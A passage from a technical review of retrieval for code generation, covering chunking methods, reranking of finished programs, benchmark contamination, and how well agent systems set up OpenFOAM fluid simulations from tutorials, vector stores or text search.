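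Leakage is a common problem with collections of this type. *TRACER* (Di, Huang and Zhang, 2026) compared tasks from HumanEval, MBPP and LiveCodeBench with three other collections used to train code models, and labelled 540 pairs that an embedding model had rated as similar. In 29 pairs the two tasks were the same, and in another 108 one was a minor variant of the other.

### Syntax-based chunks in whole repositories

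Seddik and colleagues cite *cAST* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) as evidence that chunks should follow the syntax of the code. *cAST* uses the syntax tree to cut up complete source files without discarding anything. It keeps a file whole if it fits the size limit. Otherwise, it goes through the file's top-level parts in order and packs neighbouring ones together until the next would exceed the limit. If a single part is too large, such as a long class, it applies the same steps to the smaller parts inside. It measures size in characters other than spaces and line breaks, so code with many short lines doesn't produce unusually small chunks.

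Compared with fixed-size chunks, this method raised recall@5 by up to 4.3 points on RepoEval, the benchmark of functions missing from real repositories. StarCoder2's pass@1 rose by an average of 5.5 points across the three search models in the main comparison. With the best of these search models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved eight more bugs on SWE-bench Lite, a gain of 2.7 points.

The SWE-bench result is weaker when averaged over all five search models that Zhang and colleagues tried there. Claude 3.7 Sonnet gained 1.3 points on average, and its score fell with one of the five. Gemini 2.5 Pro had eight attempts at each bug and solved an average of 32.6% with either kind of chunk.

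A larger comparison found no advantage over simpler cutting. Wu, Jahangirova and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Chunking Affect Retrieval-Augmented Code Completion?*, tested four ways of cutting code in 864 settings. Their models had between six and nine billion parameters, and the newest dated from February 2026. These are the percentages of completions on two sets of RepoEval tasks that exactly matched the original code:

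| Chunks | Calls to project functions | Single lines |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing retrieved | 34.1 | 43.8 |
| One function per chunk | 42.3 | 51.3 |
| cAST | 45.9 | 56.5 |
| Overlapping windows of fixed size | 46.2 | 56.9 |

Whole functions did worst, partly because they leave out everything between functions, such as imports and constants. They were also often so short that they used less of the available space in the prompt. Increasing that space from 2,048 to 8,192 tokens raised scores by up to 4.2 points, more than any change in chunk size. On Java code, cAST scored 1.1 points higher than fixed windows.

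Short blocks gave good results on HumanEval, whose problems are self-contained, but a missing line in a repository often depends on other project code, which a longer prompt is more likely to include.

*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) notes that syntax-based cutting needs a fallback for code the parser cannot read, and that it can separate a chunk from the comment above it, which may state a rule the code doesn't express. Both problems are likely in tutorials because incomplete snippets are common there.

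### Choosing among finished programs

The largest gains in the study came after the code was written. For each task, every model wrote one program without retrieval and one with each of the five kinds of retrieved code. A reranker, which here ranks finished programs and not documents, then chose one of the six in three steps:

1. It discarded programs that were not valid Python.
2. It ran the rest and discarded those that raised an error.
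3. It embedded the request and the remaining programs and returned the program most similar to the request.

The five open models solved an average of 59.8% of HumanEval this way, 4.8 points more than with blocks alone. On MBPP they solved 60.6%, a gain of 12.4 points. A reranker that always picked a correct program when there was one would have reached 69.8% on HumanEval and 63.0% on MBPP. The actual reranker's last step measures only how closely a program resembles the request, so it can easily rank a plausible program with a small mistake above a correct one.

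The gap of only 2.4 points on MBPP is suspiciously small for such a simple method. The earlier version reports that 60% of the MBPP programs CodeLlama-7B wrote without retrieval raised errors in the second step, and 62% failed the benchmark. For programs written with blocks, the figures were 55% and 54%. A program with a wrong answer usually runs without an error unless a test checks the result, so the similar figures suggest that the second step may have run some of the benchmark's own tests. If it did, the reranker had information that a real user would lack. However, the reranker did worse than blocks alone on some mathematical topics, which would be surprising if it had used all the tests.

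The study also cannot show that retrieval was needed for these gains, because the reranker was never run on six programs written without retrieval. In other studies, choosing among programs helped even when nothing was retrieved. *Inference-Time Code Selection via Symbolic Equivalence Partitioning* (Cho and Wang, 2026) grouped ten programs by what they do and chose one from the largest group, which raised average accuracy from 75.4% to 82.6% on HumanEval+, a version of HumanEval with many more tests. In *Improving Code Generation via Small Language Model-as-a-judge* (2026), Qwen2.5-Coder-3B scored 36.1% with one program, 37.7% with a random choice among ten, and 52.1% when small models judged the ten.

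Running candidate programs on varied inputs seems to be a much better way to choose among them than textual similarity. In *Semantic Voting*, Jiang, Yi and Zhu (2026) had a language model describe kinds of input, such as an empty list or a list with duplicates, and then generate examples of each. They ran 50 candidate programs on these inputs and compared the results. This raised Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite's score on HumanEval+ from 75.6% with a single program to about 93%. The method missed an available correct program on only 1.5% to 2.7% of problems. These results are only loosely comparable with those for the older open models, because choosing is easier when most of the candidates are correct.

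### Different errors, and the topics that suffered

Retrieval also changed how programs failed. Seddik and colleagues counted the errors on MBPP with nothing retrieved and with blocks:

| Error | StarCoder2 | CodeLlama-7B | DeepSeek-Coder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong result in a test | 198 → 147 | 180 → 162 | 135 → 146 |
| Undefined name | 51 → 64 | 138 → 65 | 64 → 78 |
| Wrong type of value | 11 → 8 | 28 → 37 | 4 → 16 |
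| Invalid syntax | 2 → 0 | 0 → 1 | 0 → 0 |
| Bad indentation | 0 → 18 | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 |
| Other | 3 → 7 | 11 → 4 | 5 → 9 |

With retrieval, CodeLlama-7B used undefined names in 73 fewer programs, the largest change in the table. But the counts without retrieval may be too high, because they add up to 357 failures out of 500, while the model's reported score of 38% implies only about 310.

StarCoder2 gave fewer wrong results but made 18 indentation errors that it had not made before. Python uses indentation to group statements, so a model that copies a block from the middle of a function can easily break its own program. Cutting code into blocks may also explain some of the extra undefined names in StarCoder2's and DeepSeek-Coder's programs. The block in the rabbit example uses `totalWeight` and `amountEaten`, which the original function defined elsewhere. Copying code that expects a different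 kind of input can cause type errors.

Blocks improved results in seven of ten MBPP topics but lowered them in text processing and data structures for all three models. Seddik and colleagues give the example of a function that swaps capital and small letters, turning "Hello" into "hELLO". An embedding model may treat "Hello" mainly as a greeting and retrieve code about greetings. They also say that language models often treat "Hello" and "hello" as identical, which is doubtful because models generally receive them as different tokens.

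Their other explanation is more convincing. Tasks in these topics often depend on small details, such as whether a range includes its last element or where a space goes, so code for a nearly identical task can lead the model to the wrong version. The reranker did especially well in the same topics, which means at least one of the six programs was often correct. It did worse than blocks alone in mathematics, optimisation and algorithms, probably because a program with a wrong formula can look as relevant as a correct one.

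### Strong models on familiar problems

Seddik and colleagues also gave the code collection to four commercial models. These are the percentages of HumanEval problems they solved:

| Model | Nothing retrieved | With retrieved code | Chosen by the reranker | Perfect choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku | 74.4 | 67.7–73.8 | 73.8 | 87.8 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 87.2 | 82.9–86.0 | 87.8 | 95.1 |
| GPT-4o | 88.4 | 89.0–89.6 | 89.6 | 95.7 |
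| Claude Sonnet 4 | 96.3 | 94.5–95.1 | 95.7 | 100.0 |

Blocks raised the open models' average by 6.0 points but lowered the commercial models' average by 2.8. On MBPP, the commercial models averaged 76.6% without retrieval and between 76.2% and 76.8% with retrieved code. The reranker raised their average to 77.6%, although Claude Sonnet 4 did slightly worse with it than without retrieval.

Claude Sonnet 4, a model from 2025, solved 158 of the 164 HumanEval problems without retrieval, so even perfect retrieval could have added only six. It solved each of those six in at least one of the runs with retrieved code, but in every such run it also failed problems it had solved without retrieval, and its total was always below 158. This looks more like the effect of varying the prompt than of supplying missing knowledge.

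Newer models leave just as little room for improvement. Jiang and colleagues report that Gemini 3.1 Pro, with one attempt per problem, solved 93.9% of HumanEval+ and 96.6% of MBPP+, which have stricter tests than the original benchmarks. *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026) describes the two as "legacy anchors" that now serve only for comparison with earlier work. It also notes that popular code benchmarks overlap substantially with public training data and that models score higher on the overlapping problems. According to *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026), this contamination has recently become much worse and now affects models even before their final stages of training.

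HumanEval and MBPP are poor tests of whether retrieved text supplies useful knowledge, because current models already know the Python these benchmarks require. They can still show that retrieved text distracts a model. *Are you Synthesizing or Recalling?* (2026) argues that retrieved examples can compete with what the model already knows. A weaker model may improve because of a leaked answer or a change in the form of the prompt, as the two worked examples suggest. If a strong model does not improve, that is weak evidence of how it would do with a library it has never seen.

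Results on unfamiliar functions are very different. Liu and colleagues found that Qwen-7B solved 51.0% of the tasks in NovelAPIBench when given five retrieved chunks. The benchmark includes only tasks that the model had failed unaided, so the gain would be smaller on an ordinary mix of requests. However, the benchmark's tasks are the kind for which a programmer would open a tutorial, and nobody seems to have tried the labelled tutorial fields on them. The effect of the fields on a strong model is also unknown, because the commercial models in the January 2026 study received only retrieved code.

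## OpenFOAM tutorials in a vector store

OpenFOAM is a free program for computational fluid dynamics, which calculates how liquids and gases move. Engineers use it for problems such as the airflow around a car. The models of 2024 had been trained on far less OpenFOAM code than Python of the kind in HumanEval and MBPP.

OpenFOAM reads its settings from a folder of text files called a case. The `system` folder sets the time step, the length of the run and the numerical methods. The `constant` folder describes the fluid and the turbulence model. The `0` folder holds the starting and boundary values, with one file for each quantity, such as pressure or velocity. A case also needs a mesh, the grid of cells where the program does its calculations. Somasekharan, Yue and colleagues (2025) report in *CFDLLMBench* that a typical case has six or seven files and 300 to 600 lines.

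These files depend on one another. A different turbulence model may need an extra file of boundary values, and every file in `0` has to use the same boundary names as the mesh. A mistake can stop the run or, worse, let it finish with a wrong result.

OpenFOAM became a common test of example retrieval because it comes with a large set of complete, runnable tutorial cases that share the same layout, and many requests are variations on one of them. The program also prints an error message when it cannot run a case, so a system can test what it writes. Models also did poorly without help. When Somasekharan and colleagues gave them only the written request, Claude 3.5 Sonnet produced a case that ran for 7 of 110 tasks adapted from tutorials, and GPT-4o for none.

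### MetaOpenFOAM

In July 2024, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *MetaOpenFOAM*, described a system that turns a request in plain language into a finished simulation. It uses GPT-4o in four roles, and most of them search for something different:

| Role | Retrieved text | Job |
|---|---|---|
| Architect | List of files in the most similar tutorial case | Lists the files the new case needs |
| InputWriter | Contents of similar tutorial files | Writes and rewrites the files |
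| Runner | Run script of a similar case, list of commands | Writes the run script and runs it |
| Reviewer | None | Reads the error and picks the files to change |

The vector store holds the tutorials in three parts: file lists, file contents and run scripts. Each file-list entry begins with the case's name, type of flow, category and solver (the OpenFOAM program that does the calculation). The Architect rewrites the user's request in the same four fields before searching, so the query looks like the entries it has to match.

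If the simulation stops with an error, the Reviewer decides which files are responsible, the InputWriter rewrites them and the Runner tries again, up to 20 times. In one case, a simulation of turbulence in a box, the first error was a missing boundary setting in the mesh file. The InputWriter fixed that, but the simulation stopped again because the velocity file had no entry for one of the boundaries. The InputWriter rewrote that file too, and the simulation ran.

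Chen and colleagues tested the system on eight tasks, ten times each. They scored every run from 0 (no mesh) to 4. A run that reached its end time got a 3, and a 4 also required a person to confirm that it met the request. Only a 4 counted as a pass. They then removed parts of the system:

| Version | Pass@1 | Average repair rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 85% | 5.7 |
| Reviewer cannot change the list of files | 70% | 7.7 |
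| No Reviewer | 27.5% | 0 |
| No retrieval | 0% | 19.2 |

Without retrieval, GPT-4o failed all 80 runs, although it had nearly 20 rounds per run to learn from the error messages. Chen and colleagues conclude that its training data probably contained too little OpenFOAM input.

### The pitzDaily run

One task was to simulate "pitzDaily", a tutorial case of flow through a channel with a sudden step, at an inlet speed of 5 metres per second. Without retrieval, the system ran a simulation to its end time, but on a cube of 20 × 20 × 20 cells instead of the channel. OpenFOAM had no error to report because a cube is a valid shape, and the repair loop could not have caught the mistake because it stops once the simulation has finished.

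The example also shows a problem with the ablation. The request named the tutorial but did not describe the channel, so GPT-4o could get the shape only from the database or from memory. In one version of the pitzDaily tutorial, the run script builds the mesh from a file in OpenFOAM's own tutorial folder, so a model that retrieves the script can get the right channel by copying one line. Removing retrieval therefore removed part of the task description along with the examples. An engineer with a new channel would have to describe it anyway, so the fall from 85% to 0 does not show how much retrieval would help in that case.

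The eight tasks, all modified tutorials, are a very small sample. The ten repeats add little because Chen and colleagues set GPT-4o to give almost the same answer each time. They also ran a second version of the tasks with slightly different requirements. The average was again 85%, but some individual results changed a lot. Passes on one task rose from six in ten to ten in ten when the speed of a moving wall went from 1 to 2 metres per second. Passes on another fell from ten to none when the simulation had to run ten times longer.

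Retrieval also seems to help when it finds the wrong case. For the lid-driven cavity task, which has a moving wall, the closest match was a tutorial on liquid sloshing in a cylinder. Six of the ten runs still passed, compared with none without retrieval. OpenFOAM has a lid-driven cavity tutorial, so the search probably missed a case that was in the store. The sloshing case could at least have given the model an example of how OpenFOAM files look. A poor match can still hurt results, though. In *MetaOpenFOAM 2.0* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2025), which added plotting and analysis of results, the turbulence-in-a-box task scored lowest among the simulation types, and the researchers think a poor match was the likely reason.

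### Four indexes in Foam-Agent

Foam-Agent, which appeared in May 2025, divides the work similarly but has four separate indexes. *Foam-Agent 2.0* (Yue, Somasekharan and colleagues, 2025) describes one for the structure of tutorial cases, one for their detailed settings, one for run scripts and one for the documentation of OpenFOAM's commands. The system retrieves the five closest entries from the index that fits the current step. It writes the `system` files first, then `constant`, then `0`, and includes the files already written in each new file's prompt.

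Yue and colleagues compared the four indexes with a single one on 110 tasks, using Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Without the Reviewer, 57.3% of the simulations ran with four indexes and 44.6% with one. *Foam-Agent* (2025), the paper on the first version, gives the same figures. With the Reviewer, 88.2% and 84.6% ran, a difference of only four tasks. The Reviewer evidently used error messages to make up for most of what the poorer search had missed.

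The widely cited 88.2% is the share of simulations that ran, and it doesn't measure whether their results were correct. Both versions in the comparison used retrieval, so it doesn't show how well Foam-Agent performs without retrieval.

*IteraSim RAG* (Kumar, 2026) describes OpenFOAMGPT (Pandey et al., 2025) as a single agent that searches one vector store and corrects its errors in a loop. OpenFOAMGPT completed all six of its test cases with retrieval and the reasoning model o1, and one of the six with GPT-4o and no retrieval. Both the model and the retrieval changed between these runs, so the gain could come from either.

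Yue and colleagues also report results for OpenFOAMGPT, 37.3% with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 45.5% with GPT-4o. The original's code was not public, so they tested Foam-Agent without the Reviewer as a substitute. According to Kumar, the original does correct its errors, so these figures are a poor guide to how well it works.

### Four searches for one request

Kumar's own system, IteraSim RAG (July 2026), changes how the search works. A language model first rewrites the request in three ways: as a question about physics, as a list of OpenFOAM terms and as a troubleshooting question. The system searches with all three and with the original, then merges the four ranked lists. Each chunk $d$ gets the score

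$$s(d)=\sum_{r}\frac{1}{60+\mathrm{rank}_r(d)}$$

where the sum covers the lists that contain the chunk. A chunk that comes third in all four lists scores 4/63, or 0.063. One that comes first in a single list and is missing from the others scores 1/61, or 0.016. This favours chunks that suit several versions of the request.

Tutorial files repeat a lot of the same text, so the top results could easily be near-copies of one another. The system therefore picks its chunks one at a time, and each time takes the one with the highest value of

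$$\lambda\cos(d,q)-(1-\lambda)\max_{d'\in S}\cos(d,d')$$

Here $q$ is the request, $S$ is the set of chunks already chosen, and the cosines compare embeddings. The second term lowers the value of a chunk that resembles one already in the set. $\lambda$ is 0.6 for requests to set up a simulation. The system also gives the model about 1,200 lines of curated notes on choosing solvers, turbulence models and boundary conditions.

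Kumar mainly measured coverage, roughly the share of expected terms, such as solver and file names, that appear in the retrieved text. Coverage averaged 77.9% over 28 tasks. It was highest, at 90.7%, for requests to change one setting, and lowest, at 59.1%, for new cases described from scratch. One task, about particles in a gas, reached only 26.7% because the collection held little about the solver it needed, which no search method can fix.

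The ablation used 30 other queries:

| Version | Coverage |
|---|---|
| Complete | 75.6% |
| Any OpenFOAM version allowed in the results | 77.5% |
| Near-copies not filtered out | 65.0% |
| Original request only | 25.9% |
| No curated notes | 25.5% |

Searching with several versions of the request seems to help a great deal, but the last row makes the table hard to interpret. Kumar writes elsewhere that the notes cannot affect coverage because the system adds them after the search, yet removing them caused the largest drop. Kumar also has a financial interest in the company that develops the search engine.

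High coverage does not guarantee a working simulation, and Kumar has not yet published agent-written runs for the 28 tasks. The paper does include one agent-written run, a lid-driven cavity with the standard tutorial settings, and its result looked the same as the tutorial's. In another test, Kumar deleted the fluid's viscosity from a cavity case. The Reviewer put in 1.5 × 10⁻⁵, about the value for air, and the simulation ran to the end. The standard cavity tutorial uses 0.01, so if the broken case was a copy of it, the fluid in the repaired case was more than 600 times less viscous than the tutorial's. Kumar reports that the repair recovered the standard solution, which would be surprising with such a low viscosity.

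### FoamBench

FoamBench, one part of CFDLLMBench, checks a simulation's results as well as whether it runs. Its basic part has 110 tasks, made by varying settings such as inlet speed or wall temperature in 11 tutorials. Its advanced part has 16 expert-written cases that are not in the tutorials. Some change the turbulence model or the size of the domain, and others add an obstacle to the flow. Several of FoamBench's creators also built Foam-Agent.

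A simulation counts as correct if it finishes and its final values are close enough to those of a reference simulation. The measure is the normalised mean squared error,

$$\mathrm{NMSE}=\frac{\sum_i (y_i-\hat{y}_i)^2}{\sum_i y_i^2}\times 100\%$$

where $y_i$ are the reference values and $\hat{y}_i$ the new ones. The limit is 10%. Because the errors are squared, this is more lenient than it sounds, and a typical error can be about 32% of the typical reference value. With a limit of 1%, which allows a typical error of 10%, the best system's correct results on the basic part fell from 37 to 29.

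These are the numbers of tasks completed with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, calculated from the published rates:

| System | Basic, finished (of 110) | Basic, correct (of 110) | Advanced, correct (of 16) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foam-Agent | 92 | 37 | 4 |
| Foam-Agent, no retrieval | 52 | 27 | 2 |
| Foam-Agent, no Reviewer | 41 | 22 | 2 |
| MetaOpenFOAM | 61 | 15 | 2 |
| MetaOpenFOAM, no retrieval | 44 | 16 | 3 |
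| MetaOpenFOAM, no Reviewer | 7 | 1 | 0 |

Most of the simulations that finished were wrong. Foam-Agent finished 84% of the basic tasks but got only 34% right. Retrieval helped it finish 40 more simulations, but only 10 more were correct. Retrieval helped MetaOpenFOAM finish 17 more simulations, but no more were correct.

This differs greatly from the fall to zero in MetaOpenFOAM's own ablation, and much of the difference comes from the choice of model. Without retrieval, GPT-4o got none of the basic tasks right in either system. In Foam-Agent, GPT-4o, o3-mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Gemini 2.5 Flash got between 14% and 28% right with retrieval and at most one task in 110 without it. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was the strongest model in Foam-Agent and depended on the examples least. GPT-4o's zero in Foam-Agent may also have a technical cause. The files it produced there without retrieval had almost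 nothing in common with the reference cases, but its files were much closer to them when it had only the written request.

The basic tasks have the same weakness as the pitzDaily request. Somasekharan and colleagues left out most of the geometry because they expected retrieval to supply it. One request is for flow over a forward-facing step but doesn't give the step's height. Claude 3.5 Sonnet still got 27 basic tasks right without retrieval, presumably because it had memorized some of the tutorials in training.

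MetaOpenFOAM did not match its earlier 85% on the larger benchmark. With GPT-4o, the model used in the original study, it finished 19 of the 110 basic tasks and got 10 right. Somasekharan and colleagues checked the numerical results against a reference, while Chen and colleagues relied on a person's judgement, but this difference in scoring cannot explain why so few simulations finished. The people who ran this test had also built a competing system, and they may not have set up MetaOpenFOAM as well as its developers would have.

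The advanced scores were not much lower than the basic ones. Foam-Agent got 34% of the basic cases right and 25% of the advanced ones, while MetaOpenFOAM got 14% and 12.5%. But there are only 16 advanced cases, so each one changes the score by more than six percentage points, and that is too coarse to measure how much harder it is to work without a matching tutorial. The advanced requests also describe the geometry in full, which may offset some of the difficulty.

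In one advanced case, Foam-Agent built the wrong shape even though the request fully described a flow past two square obstacles, including their positions. Yue and colleagues later had Foam-Agent mesh a flow past two squares with Gmsh, a separate meshing program, and both obstacles were in place. When it used OpenFOAM's own meshing tools, the obstacles were missing, but the simulation still produced a flow.

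### The same systems with a 2026 model

A newer model has not closed the gap between finished and correct simulations. *EasyFoam* (Yin, Chen and colleagues, November 2026) tested MetaOpenFOAM 2.0, Foam-Agent and ChatCFD with DeepSeek-V4-Flash on all 126 FoamBench tasks and on ExtFoamBench, a new set of 100 harder tasks. A simulation was accepted only if it finished, passed checks on its numerical quality and gave the requested results within set limits, such as about 5% of the reference for a drag coefficient.

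| System | FoamBench, finished (of 126) | FoamBench, accepted (of 126) | ExtFoamBench, finished (of 100) | ExtFoamBench, accepted (of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MetaOpenFOAM 2.0 | 36 | 6 | 8 | 0 |
| Foam-Agent | 75 | 5 | 27 | 0 |
| ChatCFD | 44 | 21 | 13 | 0 |
| EasyFoam | 123 | 52 | 72 | 6 |

Foam-Agent finished many more FoamBench simulations than ChatCFD, but four times as many of ChatCFD's were accepted. Ranking the two by the share of simulations that ran would therefore put the worse one first. Doubling the strict acceptance limits raised Foam-Agent's score only from 5 to 8, so the limits are not the main reason its score is low.

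The older systems may have been at a disadvantage because their developers had worked with OpenFOAM 10, and this test used version 13. The people who designed the test also built EasyFoam, which gives a coding agent written instructions instead of a vector store. EasyFoam's built-in checks follow the same three requirements.

In one EasyFoam run, a good example caused an error that is easy to miss. The task was to simulate flow through a square bend for 500 steps and save results at regular intervals. The case had inherited the tutorial's rule for stopping the calculation once the solution has settled, so the solver exited normally after 145 steps. A version of EasyFoam that could not make repairs detected the conflict but left the rule in place. The full system deleted the rule and ran the case again, and the result passed every check.

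Yin and colleagues also ran DeepSeek-V4-Flash as an ordinary coding agent on 63 FoamBench tasks, without EasyFoam's instructions or repair step. It finished 49 tasks, 23 of them with acceptable results. With the instructions added, it finished 51 tasks, 31 of them with acceptable results. The instructions barely changed how many simulations ran, but more of the results were acceptable. This model needs less help with OpenFOAM's file format than GPT-4o did, though an ordinary coding agent may also be able to open the tutorials installed with the program, without a vector store.

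## OpenFOAM tutorials searched by a coding agent with text search

OpenFOAM's tutorials come with the program as folders of text files, so a coding agent can search them with the commands an engineer would use. `find` lists files whose names match a pattern, and `grep` prints every line that contains a given string. These commands don't need embeddings or a vector store, and they don't rank their results. In *A Preliminary Assessment of Coding Agents for CFD Workflows*, Xiao, Zhang and colleagues tested this approach in February 2026 on 13 of FoamBench's 16 advanced cases.

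### Copy the nearest tutorial

They used OpenCode, an open-source coding agent for general programming, and replaced its standard prompt with one written for OpenFOAM. The new prompt gave the agent this procedure:

1. Find the one to three tutorials closest to the request and choose one, preferably with the same type of solver, turbulence model and meshing method.
2. Copy that tutorial and change only what the request requires.
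3. Generate the mesh, check it and run the solver to the required end time.
4. If a step fails, find the first error in the log, make the smallest correct fix and run that step again.
5. Confirm that the simulation reached its end time and saved its results.

The agent typically began by listing the tutorial folders for a likely solver, with a pattern such as `**/pimpleFoam/**`. It then used `grep` to search the settings files for the name of a turbulence model or boundary condition.

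Nine of the 16 cases are close variants of tutorials and need mostly small changes to settings. With MiniMax-M2.1, the agent ran four of the nine to the end under OpenCode's default prompt and all nine under the tutorial-first prompt. Seven of the nine results had an error (NMSE) below FoamBench's limit of 0.1 (10%).

The agent attempted each task only once with each prompt. The outcomes differed on five tasks, and all five favoured the new prompt. If each of the five had been equally likely to favour either prompt, this would happen one time in 32. So the improvement is probably real, but nine tasks are too few to measure its size.

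Foam-Agent, which uses four vector indexes, finished ten of the full 16 advanced cases, according to *Does a completed simulation run mean a usable urban wind result* (2026). In the FoamBench results with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, it got four of the 16 right, so it got at most four of these nine right. The coding agent did better without an index, but it also used a newer model.

With the default prompt, the agent could still repair errors. In one run, the solver rejected the mixture type `perfectGas`, so the agent switched to `pureMixture`, which the log listed as a supported alternative, and the simulation continued. According to Xiao and colleagues, the agent had more trouble choosing settings that were stable and consistent enough to keep the simulation going. A tutorial supplies settings that already work together, which probably explains much of the gain. With a tutorial, the agent also wrote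 fewer files from scratch and used fewer tokens.

However, the new prompt also required the agent to keep fixing errors until the simulation finished, so the improvement can't be attributed to the tutorials alone. An agent given the default prompt can also open the tutorials in the OpenFOAM folder without being told to, so that prompt isn't a no-retrieval baseline.

### Tutorials and repairs measured separately

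Shi and Zhang (2026), in *What Do CAE Simulation Agents Really Need Beyond a Generic Harness?*, varied access to tutorials while keeping the limit on repairs the same. They gave FoamBench's 110 basic tasks to Claude Opus 4.6 in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent:

| Tutorials | Successful tasks (of 110) |
|---|---|
| None supplied | 89 |
| A list of tutorials that the agent could open | 102 |
| The agent had to read the relevant tutorial first | 106 |

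Offering the list accounted for 13 of the 17 extra successes, so the agent usually opened a tutorial when it needed one. Some of the gain may have come from the geometry, which the basic requests often leave out.

In another experiment, Shi and Zhang limited how many OpenFOAM commands the agent could run on each task. It succeeded on 79 tasks with a limit of two commands, 85 with three, 99 with five and 106 with ten. The last figure matches the result from the runs with compulsory tutorials, so the agent presumably had to read a tutorial throughout this experiment too. If so, repairs account for up to 27 of the 106 successes, but probably fewer, because some simulations need more than two commands even when every file is correct.

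Shi and Zhang describe a success as a result within FoamBench's error limit. But they compare their 106 successes with Foam-Agent's 97, which counts simulations that ran, whether or not the results were correct, so it is less certain what their own figure measures. Either way, 89 successes with no tutorials supplied is far better than GPT-4o's results in the older systems, where it got none of the basic tasks right without retrieval.

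### The cylinder in the wrong place

The other seven advanced cases are two-dimensional flows around obstacles, and the tutorials rarely have the right mesh for them. Xiao and colleagues tested four of the seven, with slightly rewritten requests.

One request was for a cylinder of radius 0.3 centred at (−2, 1.2), in a region 10 units long and 4 high. Using the tutorial-first prompt, MiniMax-M2.1 found an offset-cylinder tutorial whose name closely matched the request. It then reused the tutorial's mesh without moving the cylinder or resizing the region. As with the cube in MetaOpenFOAM's pitzDaily run, the mesh was valid, so the mistake did not appear in the logs.

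In two other cases, the mesh contained no obstacle. The agent produced a usable mesh only for the rectangular obstacle, and it used a different meshing tool from the one requested.

The instruction to change as little as possible may have encouraged the agent to keep the cylinder's old mesh. Xiao and colleagues report no runs of MiniMax-M2.1 with the default prompt on these tasks, so there is no way to check.

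GPT-5.2 ran all four cases to the end under both prompts, so the stronger model didn't need the tutorial-first instruction to finish. With that instruction, it opened many more tutorials, and its first meshes for the cylinder and a diamond-shaped obstacle were better than with the default prompt, so the examples may still have improved its work. Xiao and colleagues judged the resulting flows plausible from pictures but gave no figures for their numerical error, so the completed runs can't be assumed correct.

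A stronger model can also detect that a tutorial's geometry is wrong for the request and build a new mesh, so retrieving a tutorial that only nearly matches is less risky. These four cases are weak evidence of how far this ability extends. Yin and colleagues criticise the whole advanced set for varying little besides the turbulence model and geometry. Xiao and colleagues' agent often crashed the solver in early attempts at high-speed combustion, which is harder to simulate, and couldn't reliably use the logs to fix the settings.

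### When exact words are enough

OpenFOAM's tutorials suit text search because most choices in a case appear as fixed keywords in files with standard names. If an engineer asks for the kOmegaSST turbulence model, `grep` can find every tutorial that uses it by searching for the string `kOmegaSST`, and it won't return a tutorial merely because it uses a similar model.

Text search works less well when the searcher doesn't know the right term. Han, Uzuoka and Ueda (2026), in *Connecting AI Agents to Live Discrete Element Simulations*, give an example from PFC, a program that simulates soil as particles. An agent needs to set the velocity of one ball and assumes the command is `ball velocity`, but it is actually `ball attribute`.

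Han and colleagues gave the agent two ways to recover. One tool runs a BM25 search over the name, keywords and description of each command in the manual. It ranked `ball attribute` first for the query "ball velocity". The other tool lets the agent browse the manual like a table of contents. When the agent looked up the nonexistent command, this tool listed the 20 commands that begin with `ball`. The agent tried `ball property`, which was about something else, and then opened the right page. Browsing used 4,291 tokens and searching used 3,381, while the whole manual is about 241,000 tokens.

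Han and colleagues also had seven models use the same tools with another simulator to adjust a simulation of sand to match laboratory measurements. Each model had three sessions, and 20 of the 21 sessions reached the targets. The session that failed was the only one in which the model never consulted the documentation, and five of its 12 submissions failed because of incorrect calls before it produced a first result. The same model, Kimi K3, succeeded in its other two sessions, when it consulted the documentation four and seven times. This suggests that the documentation helped, but Han and colleagues did not run the models without it.

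Xue, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Embeddings vs. Grep*, measured the effect of missing terms on a larger scale. They used 1,265 descriptions of changes to ten Python projects and checked whether a search found the files that programmers had edited. One description was the title "DOC: DataFrame.reset_index names param can't be a tuple as docs state". The words "DOC" and "docs" made BM25 rank documentation files higher, and it placed the right file eighth. The embedding search ranked it first. After a language model rewrote the description in terms closer to the code, BM25 ranked the file first and the embedding search ranked it seventh.

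The researchers also had a language model guess function names, file names and error terms that might appear in the code, without seeing the answer. They added these guesses to the BM25 query. These are the nDCG@10 scores, from 0 to 1:

| Descriptions | Embeddings | BM25 | BM25 with guessed terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selected issue reports | 0.532 | 0.498 | 0.613 |
| Proposed changes, 2022 | 0.572 | 0.447 | 0.635 |
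| Proposed changes, 2023 | 0.544 | 0.455 | 0.603 |
| Proposed changes, 2026 | 0.597 | 0.539 | 0.651 |

BM25 with guessed terms scored highest in every row, although its lead over embeddings was statistically significant only for the issue reports. The same guesses helped the embedding search much less.

A coding agent does something similar when it chooses its own search words. A model that knows OpenFOAM can respond to a request for "turbulent flow past a square" by searching for `pimpleFoam` without being told the name. Xue and colleagues caution that their model may already have known the projects. An agent would probably be worse at guessing search words for a company's private library, so embeddings may be more useful there, at least until the agent has read enough of the code to learn its vocabulary.

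A text search can also find the right string in the wrong place. *How Much Static Structure Do Code Agents Need?* (2026) describes agents that used `grep` to find calls to a function but never reached the function's definition. In tests, Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, had the right file among its first five choices for 96.7% of tasks and the right function for 83.2%. An agent searching tutorials could similarly copy a line that uses a setting and miss the file that defines it.

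### What coding agents use

*Inside the Scaffold* (Rombaut, April 2026) examined the source code of 13 open-source coding agents. Eight, including OpenCode, Codex and Google's Gemini CLI, relied mainly on the model to search with tools such as `grep` and `find`. Only Moatless Tools gave the model an embedding search that it could call. The other four used methods such as a map of the links between files or a search based on the code's syntax.

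The count shows what developers chose, but Rombaut did not test which method works better. The eight choices weren't fully independent, because one of these agents is a modified copy of SWE-agent and another comes from SWE-agent's developers.

Claude Code was not in the survey because its source is not public, but it also searches with `grep` and keeps no index, according to Anthropic's *How Claude Code works in large codebases* (2026). Anthropic mainly argues that an index goes out of date. In a busy project, an embedding search can return a function that the team renamed two weeks earlier, with no sign that it has changed. Anthropic also acknowledges that its approach works best when the agent has enough information to know where to look, and that searching a huge codebase for a vague pattern can fill the model's context before any work begins. Anthropic is describing its own product, but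 its argument about outdated indexes is sound for code that changes every day. It matters much less for tutorials, which usually change only with a new release of the program.

### Keyword search against embeddings

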